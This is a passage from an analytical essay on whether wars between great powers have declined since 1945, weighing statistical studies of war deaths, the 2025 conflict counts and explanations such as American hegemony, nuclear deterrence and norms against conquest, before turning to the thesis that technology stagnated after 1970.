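Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further than Clauset. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, starting with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. The tail of these data is so heavy that the average death toll appears to be infinite. No war can kill more people than there are, so they capped the death toll in their model at the world's population. Their estimate of the true average was then at least 1.5 times the average in the record, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record is unlikely to include them.

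They found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years, and they report that their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives 136 years as the average wait between conflicts with at least ten million dead. If such conflicts follow a Poisson process, the chance of seeing none for 70 years is about 60 percent, so 70 years without one would be weak evidence of a change. The book also reports that individual waits differ from the mean by 267 years on average, more than twice what a Poisson process would produce, though poor records for the first millennium may be the reason.

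Cirillo and Taleb's evidence bears only indirectly on the long peace. Their data mix interstate wars with civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships, and several of their deadliest events, such as the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, did not involve rival great powers.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that war was in decline. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often states used force against other states they could plausibly fight. He found no long decline in that rate since the Napoleonic Wars, only a drop after the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began. The drop came as the United States became the only superpower, which fits Cowen's argument better than a break in 1945 would. But one drop in one measure can't show that American power caused it.

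Other researchers, using the same 95 wars as Clauset, have found a break soon after the Second World War. The statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort and the political scientist Håvard Nygård fitted a flexible curve to the war sizes, let its shape change once at an unknown date, and estimated that date. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) reports that the distribution of war sizes changed. The best estimate of the date was 1950, when the Korean War began, but 1939 and 1965 were also likely. After the break, the median war was smaller and the tail of the distribution was less heavy.

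This result does not strictly contradict Clauset's. He counted wars above one threshold, and his test would miss a fall in the size of a typical war. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård used the size of every war and allowed for such a change. They considered only sizes, so their result doesn't show that wars became less frequent.

Cunen and Hjort then added data on how often the word "anti-war" appears in millions of digitised books. They reasoned that if moral attitudes to war changed, the word might have become more common at the same time as wars became smaller. The estimated year of change was 1962 using the books alone and 1965 using books and battle deaths together. But the method assumes that both series changed at the same time for the same reason, so it can't test whether they did. They present it as an illustration and warn that weak data can contaminate good data.

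Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for breaks in the data without assuming a single break or a particular curve. They tested several algorithms on artificial power-law data with planted breaks, chose those that found the breaks, and applied them to two databases that include civil wars. In the raw Correlates of War data, they found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Across all their analyses, the breaks clustered mainly around 1910 and 1950, with other clusters in the 1830s and in 1994.

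The breaks show a change, but not a simple decline. Those around 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars, which fits the idea that the early twentieth century was unusually violent and that violence then returned to a more usual level. The break in 1994 was clearest when Fagan and colleagues divided deaths by world population. They connect it with the end of the Cold War and a decline in ethnic conflict, which mostly occurs within states.

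The most recent analysis seems to confirm the two main breaks, but it is not independent support for the long peace. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) found breaks at 1913 and 1946 in much the same data. Its algorithm takes advance guesses about where breaks should be and makes it harder to place one elsewhere. Jacobs and Chen supplied 1914 and 1939, the years the world wars began. The data did shift the later break by seven years, and a standard algorithm without the guesses found several additional breaks. The paper's purpose was to demonstrate the algorithm.

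### Deaths or deaths per person

Several of these results change when researchers divide each war's deaths by the world population. The clearest example is *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020), which uses data on 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible turning point, van Weezel compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after it and estimated the probability that the share had fallen. He called a decline "likely" if that probability reached 66 percent, a convention from climate science.

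When war size is measured in raw deaths, the probability of a turning point, averaged across war sizes, never rose above 37 percent. With deaths per head of world population, the average probability passed 66 percent for a turning point in 1940 and stayed above that level, with 1947 the most likely date. For most war sizes on this per-head measure, large wars after 1946 made up about half the share of wars that the earlier record predicted.

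Dividing war deaths by world population greatly affects the trend because the population has grown so much. A war that killed 100,000 people in 1850 killed about eight in every 100,000 people alive, while the same war in 2000 would have killed fewer than two. If wars with the same death toll had broken out at regular intervals for two centuries, the adjusted figures would show a decline in war.

Clauset objects that the population adjustment assumes that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen, when there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The adjustment also magnifies errors in old records. On the middle estimate in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the An Lushan rebellion killed 13 million people when the world had about 240 million. Scaled to the world population of 2015, the rebellion's toll becomes 390 million and the Second World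 War's about 230 million. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that the 13 million could be ten times too high, partly because the rebellion may have killed or scattered the officials who counted taxpayers.

Steven Pinker, the psychologist who did most to popularise the idea that violence has declined, prefers the population-adjusted figures because they approximate the danger to an individual. Critics reply that nobody should be content with a falling percentage if the number of dead stays the same.

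Cowen's claim that people have lived in unusual safety is about personal risk, so deaths per person are the right measure for it. Raw numbers are a better guide to whether governments have become less likely to start or escalate wars, because a larger world population does not by itself make governments more or less cautious. The evidence that governments have changed in this way is weaker than the evidence that personal risk has fallen.

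### What the tests could miss

A failure to detect a change is not good evidence that nothing changed. Suppose the risk of a large war halved in 1940, from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.4. Even a researcher who had chosen 1940 in advance and knew the old rate exactly would reject chance at the 5 percent level only after seeing four or fewer large wars in the next 64 years. With the risk halved, there is only a 41 percent chance of so few, so the test would more likely than not miss the improvement. Clauset's test is stricter, because it allows for a quiet stretch anywhere in the record.

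Clauset acknowledges that with 95 wars, only about two dozen of them large, his results can't rule out a change, though he thinks they do rule out a dramatic one. That last claim seems slightly too strong, since many people would call a halving dramatic. It is safer if "dramatic" means that large wars have become nearly impossible.

Methods that search for a break can put it in the wrong place. Fagan and colleagues tested their methods on 600 artificial wars with a single planted break. Only about a third of the breaks found by the best method were within eight wars of the planted one, or about three years of history. An estimate such as 1950 is therefore compatible with a change in 1945, and probably with one several years further away.

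Opposite changes in different regions may also cancel out in the worldwide total. Clauset suggests that wars became rarer among European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He calls it a "profound mystery" that the figures look so stable over two centuries in which population, technology and the number of states changed greatly. If the regional explanation is correct, a stationary model could fit the whole world and still be wrong about Europe.

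### Wars between great powers

The long peace is a claim about great powers, but the tests above also include many wars between other countries. Clauset's 95 wars include the four-day "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969. A change confined to the great powers would involve only a handful of wars and could easily go undetected in the full set.

The political scientist Jack Levy compiled the standard list of wars with great powers on both sides in *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983). He treated China as a great power from 1949, so his list ends with the Korean War. He counted 64 such wars between 1495 and 1975, or one every seven and a half years. At that rate, nearly ten more should have broken out between 1953 and 2026, and the chance of none would be less than one in 10,000.

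Most of the decline in war between great powers came long before 1945. Great powers fought one another in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Between the battle of Waterloo in 1815 and the First World War, they fought only four wars: the Crimean War, the Italian war of 1859, and Prussia's wars against Austria and France. Nuclear weapons and American alliances can't explain a decline that began more than a century before either existed.

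A fairer comparison starts in 1815. The four nineteenth-century wars and the two world wars make six in the 130 years to 1945, followed by none in the 81 years to 2026. If the risk had been constant throughout, each of the six would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in those 211 years. The chance that all six fell in the first 130 is

(130 ÷ 211)^6 ≈ 0.055

or between 5 and 6 percent. If Korea counts, there were seven wars and one of them came after 1945, and the chance of no more than one in the later period rises to 18 percent. If only the two world wars count, it is 38 percent. All three figures take 1945 as a date chosen in advance, so they are a little too favourable to the idea that something changed. A list that added smaller clashes, such as the Soviet and Japanese battles on the Mongolian border in 1939, would push the first figure down again.

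The evidence of a change is somewhat better for great powers than for states in general, but it depends on whether China is classified as a great power in 1950. The present gap between great-power wars has lasted at least 73 years, while the longest earlier gap in Levy's record lasted 43, from 1871 to 1914.

The assumption of a constant risk may also be wrong for any particular pair of countries. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states from 1816 to 2014. If the risk were constant, the gaps would follow an exponential distribution. Instead, they followed a power law between about eight months and 55 years, with many short gaps and more very long ones than constant risk would produce. Over most of that range, the longer two states have gone without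 a conflict, the less likely they are to have one in the next year.

The result from Okamoto and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that each pair of countries faces a constant risk of conflict, but it doesn't show that eighty years without a great-power war have made one less likely. They count threats and shows of force as conflicts, along with actual wars. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union clashed repeatedly during the Cold War, and the count of peaceful years restarted each time.

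### The record number of conflicts in 2025

The newest figures appear to contradict the long peace. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) reported 65 conflicts in 2025 with a government on at least one side. Eight of them were between states, up from two in 2023. Both totals are the highest in the program's records, which begin in 1946. The interstate conflicts included Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, India against Pakistan, and Israel against Syria.

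Uppsala counts a conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force over territory or control of the government and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. It calls a conflict a war only when at least 1,000 people die in battle in a year. Thirteen conflicts reached that level in 2025, the most since 1992. A border skirmish that kills 30 people adds as much to the number of interstate conflicts as the invasion of Ukraine, where Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths.

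*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the Uppsala data and reports the same numbers of conflicts, spread across 35 countries. It puts total deaths at more than 255,000, compared with 244,600 in Uppsala's announcement. According to Small Wars Journal, SIPRI counted only six interstate conflicts in 2025, up from three the year before.

SIPRI's lower number probably comes from different rules and data, since its recent yearbooks have drawn on ACLED, a separate monitoring project. SIPRI may also group the fighting differently. For instance, counting American and Israeli strikes on Iran as one conflict or two would change the total. Its six conflicts involved at least 13 states, so at least one must have involved three or more. Clashes near the 25-death threshold can also fall on either side of it, depending on which casualty estimates a researcher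 accepts. Two or three such decisions are enough to account for the whole gap. SIPRI and Uppsala agree on the more important point, that interstate conflicts doubled in a year.

The world also has many more states than it did in 1946. The United Nations started with 51 members and now has 193, so there are roughly 18,500 possible pairs instead of about 1,300. Most of those pairs, such as Bolivia and Latvia, have no realistic way to fight, so dividing the number of conflicts by the number of pairs would exaggerate the improvement. Still, more borders and governments create more opportunities for small conflicts.

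None of the four interstate conflicts that Uppsala names had great powers fighting directly on both sides. The war in Ukraine comes closest, because the United States and its allies have armed and financed Ukraine against Russia but have not sent their own armies to fight.

The war in Ukraine is a large one by Clauset's definition, since it caused more than three times his threshold of 26,625 battle deaths in 2025 alone. It appears to be the only interstate war of that size to have started since his data end in 2003. The expected number from then to the end of 2025 is between one and two at the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years, and between three and four at the pre-1940 rate.

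## The competing explanations for the absence of great-power war

For Cowen's argument, the cause of the long peace matters more than its length. If American power has kept other great powers from fighting, the peace will probably weaken as American power does. If the cause is instead nuclear weapons or a general dislike of war, the United States could lose much of its power without a great-power war breaking out.

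The peace may not need a special cause. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) examines major powers in pairs and dates the Cold War peace from 1947 to 1989, a span of 42 years. Between 1816 and 2000, pairs of major powers accumulated 2,660 years of peace, containing 881 overlapping 42-year stretches, so a peace of that length between two of them was fairly ordinary. Britain and France stayed at peace from 1816 to 1940, despite two arms races and a fear of French invasion that led the British government to build coastal forts. But a long peace between one pair is less surprising than a peace among all the major powers at once, which is what most scholars have tried to explain.

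### American power

Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world is more orderly when a dominant state, or hegemon, gains enough from order to maintain it. It began in economics. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, some country had to keep buying foreign goods in a slump, keep lending abroad and act as lender of last resort in a panic.

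The political scientist Robert Gilpin extended the idea to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state that wins a major war sets rules that suit it. Other states then grow faster, partly because the winner spends so much on defending its position, and eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power. Gilpin argued that in the past another major war had usually resolved the mismatch.

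Robert Kagan gave the popular version in Brookings' *America Has Made the World Freer, Safer and Wealthier*. He argues that great powers fought constantly when there were many of them and stopped once everyone knew who had the upper hand. He calls international order "an imposition" and expects the present one to last only as long as its beneficiaries are willing and able to defend it.

The theory best explains events inside the American alliance system. West Germany and Japan had both invaded their neighbours within living memory, yet they accepted limits on their forces and relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Without American guarantees, these countries would have had more reason to arm, and their neighbours would have had more reason to worry about them.

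The American-leadership explanation does worse with the Soviet Union, which never accepted that leadership and was the country most likely to fight the United States. In 1975, when the two nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, nobody could have been certain which side was stronger. The political scientist John Mueller (2020), in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, adds that the United States was often a follower in building the Western order, because Western European governments had to pull it into NATO. Kagan's side can cite the same fact as support, since governments that beg for protection presumably fear what would happen without it.

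### Two superpowers watching each other

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1986), gave the period its name. He thought the Cold War itself had been a source of stability, partly because it had only two main players. With n great powers, the number of pairs that could fight is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

which gives 28 pairs for eight powers and one for two. The Cold War was never quite that simple if Britain, France and China count as major powers. Even so, Siverson and Ward found an average of 11.8 pairs a year from 1947 to 2000, compared with 19.9 from 1871 to 1913.

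Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that two powers also find it easier to judge each other. Each of several powers depends on allies it can't control and may misjudge the strength of the opposing coalition. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it could not risk losing its only dependable ally. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's, so neither had to follow an ally into war. When China broke with the Soviet Union and France left NATO's military command, the balance between the superpowers hardly changed.

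Gaddis gave almost as much weight to reconnaissance satellites, according to an essay on the website E-International Relations. Each superpower developed some means of attacking the other's satellites but let them pass overhead. This mattered because fear that the other side has a hidden lead can start an arms race or a war. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many officials in Washington had believed.

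The same essay draws on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who objected that the tensest years of the Cold War came before any real balance existed. During the first Berlin crisis, in the late 1940s, the Soviet Union was closer to Britain than to the United States by the usual measures of power. A defender can reasonably answer that bipolarity requires two states far ahead of the rest, even if they are unequal, but the theory still rests mainly on one case.

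The superpowers also had the advantages of being far apart and having no serious border dispute. A study of disputes from 1816 to 1980, cited by E-International Relations, found that a quarter of those close to home escalated to war, compared with only 2 percent of distant ones. The main exception was Berlin, where American and Soviet troops faced each other and some of the worst crises occurred.

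### Nuclear deterrence and luck

Waltz's other main explanation was nuclear weapons, which he later called "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990). He argued that a country can deter an attack it couldn't stop if it has second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive the attack and could punish the attacker. A state facing such forces has little reason to start a war, because small gains are hardly worth the risk and pursuing large ones could bring about its own destruction. Waltz contrasted the British and French leaders who blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both drew back during the Cuban missile crisis.

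No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, but the fighting stayed local both times. Deterrence also helps explain where the Cold War's violence happened. Levy's *War and Peace* (2017) describes a shift in warfare after 1945 from major powers to minor ones and from Europe to other regions. This is roughly what one would expect if the superpowers were afraid to fight each other but still wanted to compete. American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998) argues that the West was already winning the Cold War by the early 1960s and that nuclear weapons probably prolonged it.

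Scott Sagan, another political scientist, challenged Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book they wrote together as a debate. Waltz had treated states as cautious decision-makers, while Sagan looked at the organisations that handle the weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

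Three incidents show what Sagan was worried about. On 27 October 1962, American destroyer crews dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to arm it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing and stood down. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

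In 1979 the safeguards worked as intended, since a second set of sensors corrected the first. In 1962 and 1983 a good deal depended on who was on duty. Waltz's supporters can reply that fear of nuclear war is exactly what made these men careful, and that none of the false alarms led to a launch. But the clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been

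0.99^77 ≈ 0.46

or nearly even. Deterrence could have worked very well, or it could have carried a risk that few people would knowingly accept, and the record would quite likely look the same. It could also have made great-power wars rarer while making the next one far deadlier.

### The norm against conquest

States used to gain territory by war routinely. In a 2001 article on what he called the territorial integrity norm, the political scientist Mark Zacher found that about four in five territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands. After 1945 the share fell to around three in ten. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro attributed the change to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. They estimated that an average state could expect to suffer a conquest about once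 in a human lifetime before the pact, and once or twice in a thousand years after 1948.

They argued that outlawing war changed the legal effect of conquest. Before 1928, other governments treated a conqueror's title to land as valid. Afterwards they increasingly refused to recognise it, so a conqueror could hold land for decades without legally owning it. This norm removes one of the main rewards of war, which had tempted great powers more than most states.

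In a 2020 article in *International Organization*, Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them had remained much more common than Zacher thought. Governments increasingly seized small areas, often without garrisons or inhabitants, and then tried to avoid a war over them. If respect for borders were the main restraint, uninhabited areas should be nearly as safe from seizure as cities. The pattern looks more like the result of fear of war, with respect for borders adding some restraint.

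Mueller goes further and calls the norm redundant, arguing that states that have given up war don't need a rule against conquest. That seems too strong. Governments can still use the rule to decide when to impose sanctions and whose side to take, as they did when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990. Cohrs (2026), in *The struggle for a liberal world order*, argues that an order's durability depends on whether states see its rules as legitimate, and he finds that Western attempts to build a liberal order involved double standards from the beginning.

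### Trade and democracy

War between countries that trade heavily destroys markets and supplies that both need. Elected governments have to answer to the people who would fight and pay for a war. Two democracies may also find it easier to trust each other's promises, because each can watch the other's parliament and press. The main evidence for the effect of democracy is that established democracies have almost never fought one another. Western Europe since 1945 is the best example, and its governments deliberately used trade to prevent war. In 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed pooling French and German coal and steel to make war "materially impossible".

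Neither trade nor shared democracy can account for peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded little and were not both democracies. Gaddis thought their economic independence was fortunate because it gave them less to quarrel about. Trade did not prevent Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, although Britain had been Germany's largest export market the year before. Defenders of these explanations can fairly limit their claim to the Western democracies, or to China after it opened its economy.

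Mueller thinks peace mostly led to trade and democracy, rather than the other way around. Countries that expect war try not to depend on foreigners, and democracy is harder to build under the threat of invasion. He is probably right about part of this, but trade and democracy could also have reinforced peace, and the French and German experience suggests that they did.

### Mueller's thesis

Mueller's own explanation is that people in developed countries stopped regarding war as acceptable. Before 1914, respectable European and American writers commonly described war as noble and cleansing and peace as corrupting, but hardly anyone did after the First World War. He isn't sure why this war had such an effect when earlier ones had also been terrible, but notes that it was the first to follow a substantial organised peace movement, whose arguments people already knew.

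The Second World War is an obvious problem for Mueller's argument. He replies that Japan had barely taken part in the First World War and had not learned its lesson, and that in Germany only Hitler was willing to risk another great war.

Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the Cold War would have stayed cold without the bomb. In his view, both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won by 1945, and Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Soviet leaders also knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent them more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives during the war. Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, the United States could still have mobilised and worn the Soviet Union down, as it had Japan.

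Soviet archives partly support Mueller. In the 2020 article, he cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that Warsaw Pact plans assumed a war that NATO had started. But successful deterrence would also explain the absence of plans for an unprovoked attack. Mueller answers that believers in deterrence have to show that Soviet leaders were ever willing to risk another catastrophe like the one they had just survived. This puts the whole burden of proof on those who credit deterrence, although neither side can test what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

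Mueller's account of Hitler raises a deeper problem. If one man could start a world war while nearly everyone around him dreaded it, then public aversion to war does not protect against a determined leader. Mueller partly concedes this, since he would keep a small number of nuclear weapons in case another Hitler appears.

### Concentrated power and cooperation

Daniel Geller and Konstantinos Travlos tested power and cooperation together in a study of the years from 1816 to 2007, treating each of the 192 years as one observation (Travlos 2020, *Publication Summary*). For each year, they counted the interstate wars that began and added up the battle deaths, length and months of participation of the wars that ended. They then used regression analysis to identify which features of the international system were associated with more or less war.

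Three of the features concerned power: the number of major powers, the leading one's share of their combined capability, and how unequally that capability was spread among them all. The fourth was cooperation, which Geller and Travlos scored by adding and subtracting points:

- One point if nearly all the major powers belonged to a common security body or had recently met in a peace congress.
- One point if nearly all of them belonged to an alliance that was not aimed at another major power.
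- Minus one and a half points if some of them had allied against others. For the years after 1945, rivalries linked by an alliance counted instead.

The years just after Napoleon's defeat scored 2, the period from 1950 to 1970 scored −1.5, and the years from 1995 scored 0.5.

In a model that included all four features, cooperation and unequal capability were each associated with fewer and less deadly wars. Cooperation also seemed to reduce the harm when power became more evenly spread. Travlos infers that close cooperation among the major powers could soften the effects of an American retreat.

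The study is a useful check on theories that rely on power alone, but it is weaker evidence about the long peace than its dates suggest. It covers all interstate wars, not just those between great powers. The period from 1950 to 1970 got the lowest possible score for cooperation, yet it had no great-power war after Korea. The result for the leading power's share also changed direction. On its own, a larger share was associated with fewer wars, but in the full model it was associated with deadlier ones. The study's two measures of inequality come from the same data, so the regression may not separate their effects well.

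The study also does not isolate the effect of American dominance. It measures capability with CINC, an index on which the Soviet Union and later China overtook the United States. Germany and Japan rejoined its list of major powers in 1991, raising the total to seven in the year most scholars treat as the start of unipolarity. As in any study of this kind, peace may also have made cooperation easier, rather than cooperation helping to keep the peace.

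### What happened when American power changed

American dominance changed sharply in 1945 and 1991, and more gradually from the 2010s. The explanations imply different things about each change.

| Explanation | After 1945 | After 1991 | Since the 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| American power | Peace among allies: correct | Fewer wars as American dominance grew: mostly correct | More wars as the lead shrank: correct so far for smaller wars |
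| Two superpowers | Caution between them: correct | More danger without a balance: wrong | Caution between America and China: correct so far |
| Nuclear deterrence | Peace once both sides could retaliate: correct, but peace came earlier | No change: correct | No full-scale war between nuclear states: correct so far |
| Norm against conquest | Fewer large conquests: correct | No change: correct | Large annexations remain rare: badly damaged in Ukraine |
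| Trade and democracy | Peace among Western democracies: correct | Wider peace as both spread: mostly correct | Trading states avoid major wars: wrong about Russia |
| Aversion to war | Peace even without American power: untestable | No change: correct | Crimea would remain an exception: wrong |

The clearest failure in 1991 was the prediction that Europe would become more dangerous without two superpowers to balance each other. John Mearsheimer, a leading advocate of bipolarity, had warned of this in 1990. Yugoslavia broke up violently, but the great powers did not fight over it. Defenders can say that events never properly tested the theory, because one superpower replaced two and Mearsheimer had expected several.

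In 1986, Gaddis thought the most likely threat to the long peace was the decline of one superpower, because great powers can become desperate when they sense they are slipping. Within five years the Soviet Union had lost its empire and then ceased to exist, and its leaders did not start a war to prevent it. This is hard to explain with theories based only on power. Mueller can explain it more easily, since Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the expansionist ideology before he gave up the territory. Nuclear weapons probably helped as well, because with them even a weakened Russia had little reason to fear invasion.

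Mueller's theory did much worse after that. In 2020 he called the Ukraine episode of 2014 a "one-off" and wrote that Putin did not seem to have Hitler-like dreams of expansion by force. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022 and announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions that September. Mueller had also expected trade to restrain Putin, but Russia invaded even though it had supplied around 45 percent of the European Union's imported gas the year before. He can still say that no war between the most powerful states followed. But if aversion to war were general, the invasion of a country of some 40 million people should have been very unlikely.

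The norm against conquest did not restrain Russia, but it affected how other governments responded. In October 2022, 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's annexations in Ukraine and five voted against. Most governments still refuse to recognise them. A peace settlement that gave Russia legal title to the land would be a bigger test of the norm. American threats over Greenland have also damaged it, because the United States had done the most to enforce it in Kuwait.

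Waltz's prediction about great powers has held, but he was too optimistic about the broader effects of nuclear weapons. In 1981 he wrote that they had not led their smaller possessors "into military adventures". Russia used nuclear threats to discourage Western governments from joining the war in Ukraine, so its arsenal gave it some protection against outside intervention when it invaded. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which two nuclear powers that are afraid to fight a large war with each other may feel freer to fight smaller ones.

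Hegemonic stability theory fits the rise in interstate conflicts since 2023 better than its rivals do, but only loosely. The American lead shrank over two decades, whereas Uppsala's count of these conflicts rose from two to eight in two years. Some of the fighting also involved the United States and its partners, which is hard to explain with a theory in which the leading state keeps order. In June 2025, for example, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in support of an Israeli campaign.

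Russia invaded Ukraine, which had no American guarantee, and left the Baltic members of NATO alone. That choice fits both American hegemony and nuclear deterrence, because the American guarantee includes a nuclear threat. The two explanations are easier to tell apart in conflicts between nuclear states outside the American alliance system. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Himalayas in 2020, and India and Pakistan exchanged missile and air strikes for four days in May 2025. Neither clash became a full-scale war, although no American treaty protected any of the three countries. American diplomats did press India and Pakistan to stop, but the two clashes are still better evidence for nuclear deterrence than for hegemony.

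Deterrence is therefore the best-supported explanation for the absence of great-power war, though luck may make it look stronger than it is. American power explains more about whether smaller states get attacked. If that is right, an American decline would endanger countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan first, and would cause a great-power war mainly if a conflict over one of them drew in a second nuclear state. The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?* suggests that the United States and China, as the only two superpowers, might repeat the stability of the Cold War. Taiwan makes that comparison less reassuring, because it lies next to one superpower and has long relied on the other for its defence.

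### Which explanations depend on weapons technology

Of these explanations, nuclear deterrence depends most directly on military technology staying roughly as it is. Waltz thought most technical progress made little difference to it. The guns and range of the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight one another. Missiles don't have to defeat other missiles, so a better American missile leaves a Soviet one just as dangerous to an American city. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. A reliable way of finding submarines and mobile launchers would also weaken deterrence, because it would let a country destroy its enemy's weapons before the enemy could retaliate.

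Gaddis's account of mutual surveillance has a similar weakness, since it requires satellites that survive and images that governments can trust. American hegemony also depends on technology, but a new weapon could either shrink the American lead or extend it, depending on who built it first and how quickly others copied it.

The norm against conquest and the effects of trade and democracy do not require any particular weapon, but part of Mueller's theory depends on weapons technology. In 1988 he argued that governments avoided war after 1945 because they expected any conflict to escalate into a long and ruinous one. The governments that started both world wars had hoped to avoid that outcome by winning quickly, in 1914 and then through blitzkrieg and short campaigns in the 1930s. A weapon that seemed to make a quick, easy victory possible could revive that hope, even if it proved false.

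## Whether technology changed slowly after 1970

Cowen thinks his lifetime has seen no truly radical technological change, such as a weapon that promised a quick victory. He had been defending this claim for more than a decade when he published it on a blog, and many economists accept at least part of it. It still sounds strange, because pocket calculators and blogs both appeared during his lifetime.

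### The stagnation thesis

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that the American economy had grown quickly by using up "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children with little schooling, and the great inventions of the decades around 1900. He argued that most of it was gone by about 1973. He thought that, apart from the internet, material life had changed little since 1953, when people already drove cars and kept food in refrigerators. He did not expect the slowdown to be permanent. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), he said that big advances in AI, biotechnology and treatments for mental illness might be 15 to 20 years away.

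The economist Robert Gordon made the fullest case for a slowdown after 1970 in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. In his summary of the book, *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), he describes the hundred years from 1870 to 1970 as unique in human history. Electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived at almost the same time, and the telephone, modern chemicals and antibiotics followed. He argues that progress since 1970 has been dazzling in entertainment, communication and information processing, but slow in food, clothing, housing, transport and health.

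Gordon expects no repeat mainly because many of the gains could happen only once, such as Americans' move from the farm to the city and the end of freezing bedrooms with central heating. Travel went from the speed of a horse or sailing ship in 1820 to that of a Boeing 707 in 1958 (Gordon 2018, *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*), but airliners fly no faster today.

In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil put the decisive inventions in a shorter period, 1867 to 1914, which he argued brought the greatest technical break in history. The inventions of those years included practical dynamos, steam turbines, petrol engines, radio and synthetic ammonia. Without fertiliser made from that ammonia, farmers could not feed about two-fifths of the people alive today.

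Smil's dates make it hard to use productivity growth as a measure of invention. Most of the inventions he lists existed by 1914, but American productivity grew fastest after 1920. If electricity took that long to raise productivity, slow growth in the 1970s and 1980s could mean that inventors had run out of ideas, or only that computers were still too new to have much effect.

### A household in 1900, 1950 and 2000

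The table gives approximate figures for American homes, from census returns and historians' estimates.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | 3% | 94% | nearly all |
| Hot and cold water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet | few | 65% | 99% |
| Telephone | under 10% | 62% | 98% |
| Car | almost none | about 60% | 90% |
| Television | none | 9% | 98% |
| Computer | none | none | 51% |
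| Life expectancy at birth | 47 years | 68 years | 77 years |

In a typical home of 1900, someone carried in water and fuel and carried out ashes and slops. Gordon quotes an estimate from North Carolina in the 1880s that a housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying some 36 tons of water. Her granddaughter in 1950 probably had a tap, a refrigerator and a car. A visitor from 1950 would have recognised nearly everything in a kitchen of 2000 except the microwave oven, but would not have known what the computer in the next room was.

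Productivity statistics are meant to capture the changes in production behind this table. American power stations, for example, turned about 4 percent of the energy in their fuel into electricity in 1900, 24 percent in 1950 and 33 percent by the late 1960s. Total factor productivity (TFP) should record this kind of gain, because the same amount of fuel produced more electricity. Coal-fired stations have barely improved on 33 percent since then, although the best new gas-fired stations reach about 60 percent.

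The statistics leave out most of what happened inside the home, because GDP does not count unpaid housework. Measured productivity rises when a factory makes washing machines more cheaply, but not when the machines save their owners hours of work.

### How economists calculate TFP

Economists calculate TFP growth as a remainder:

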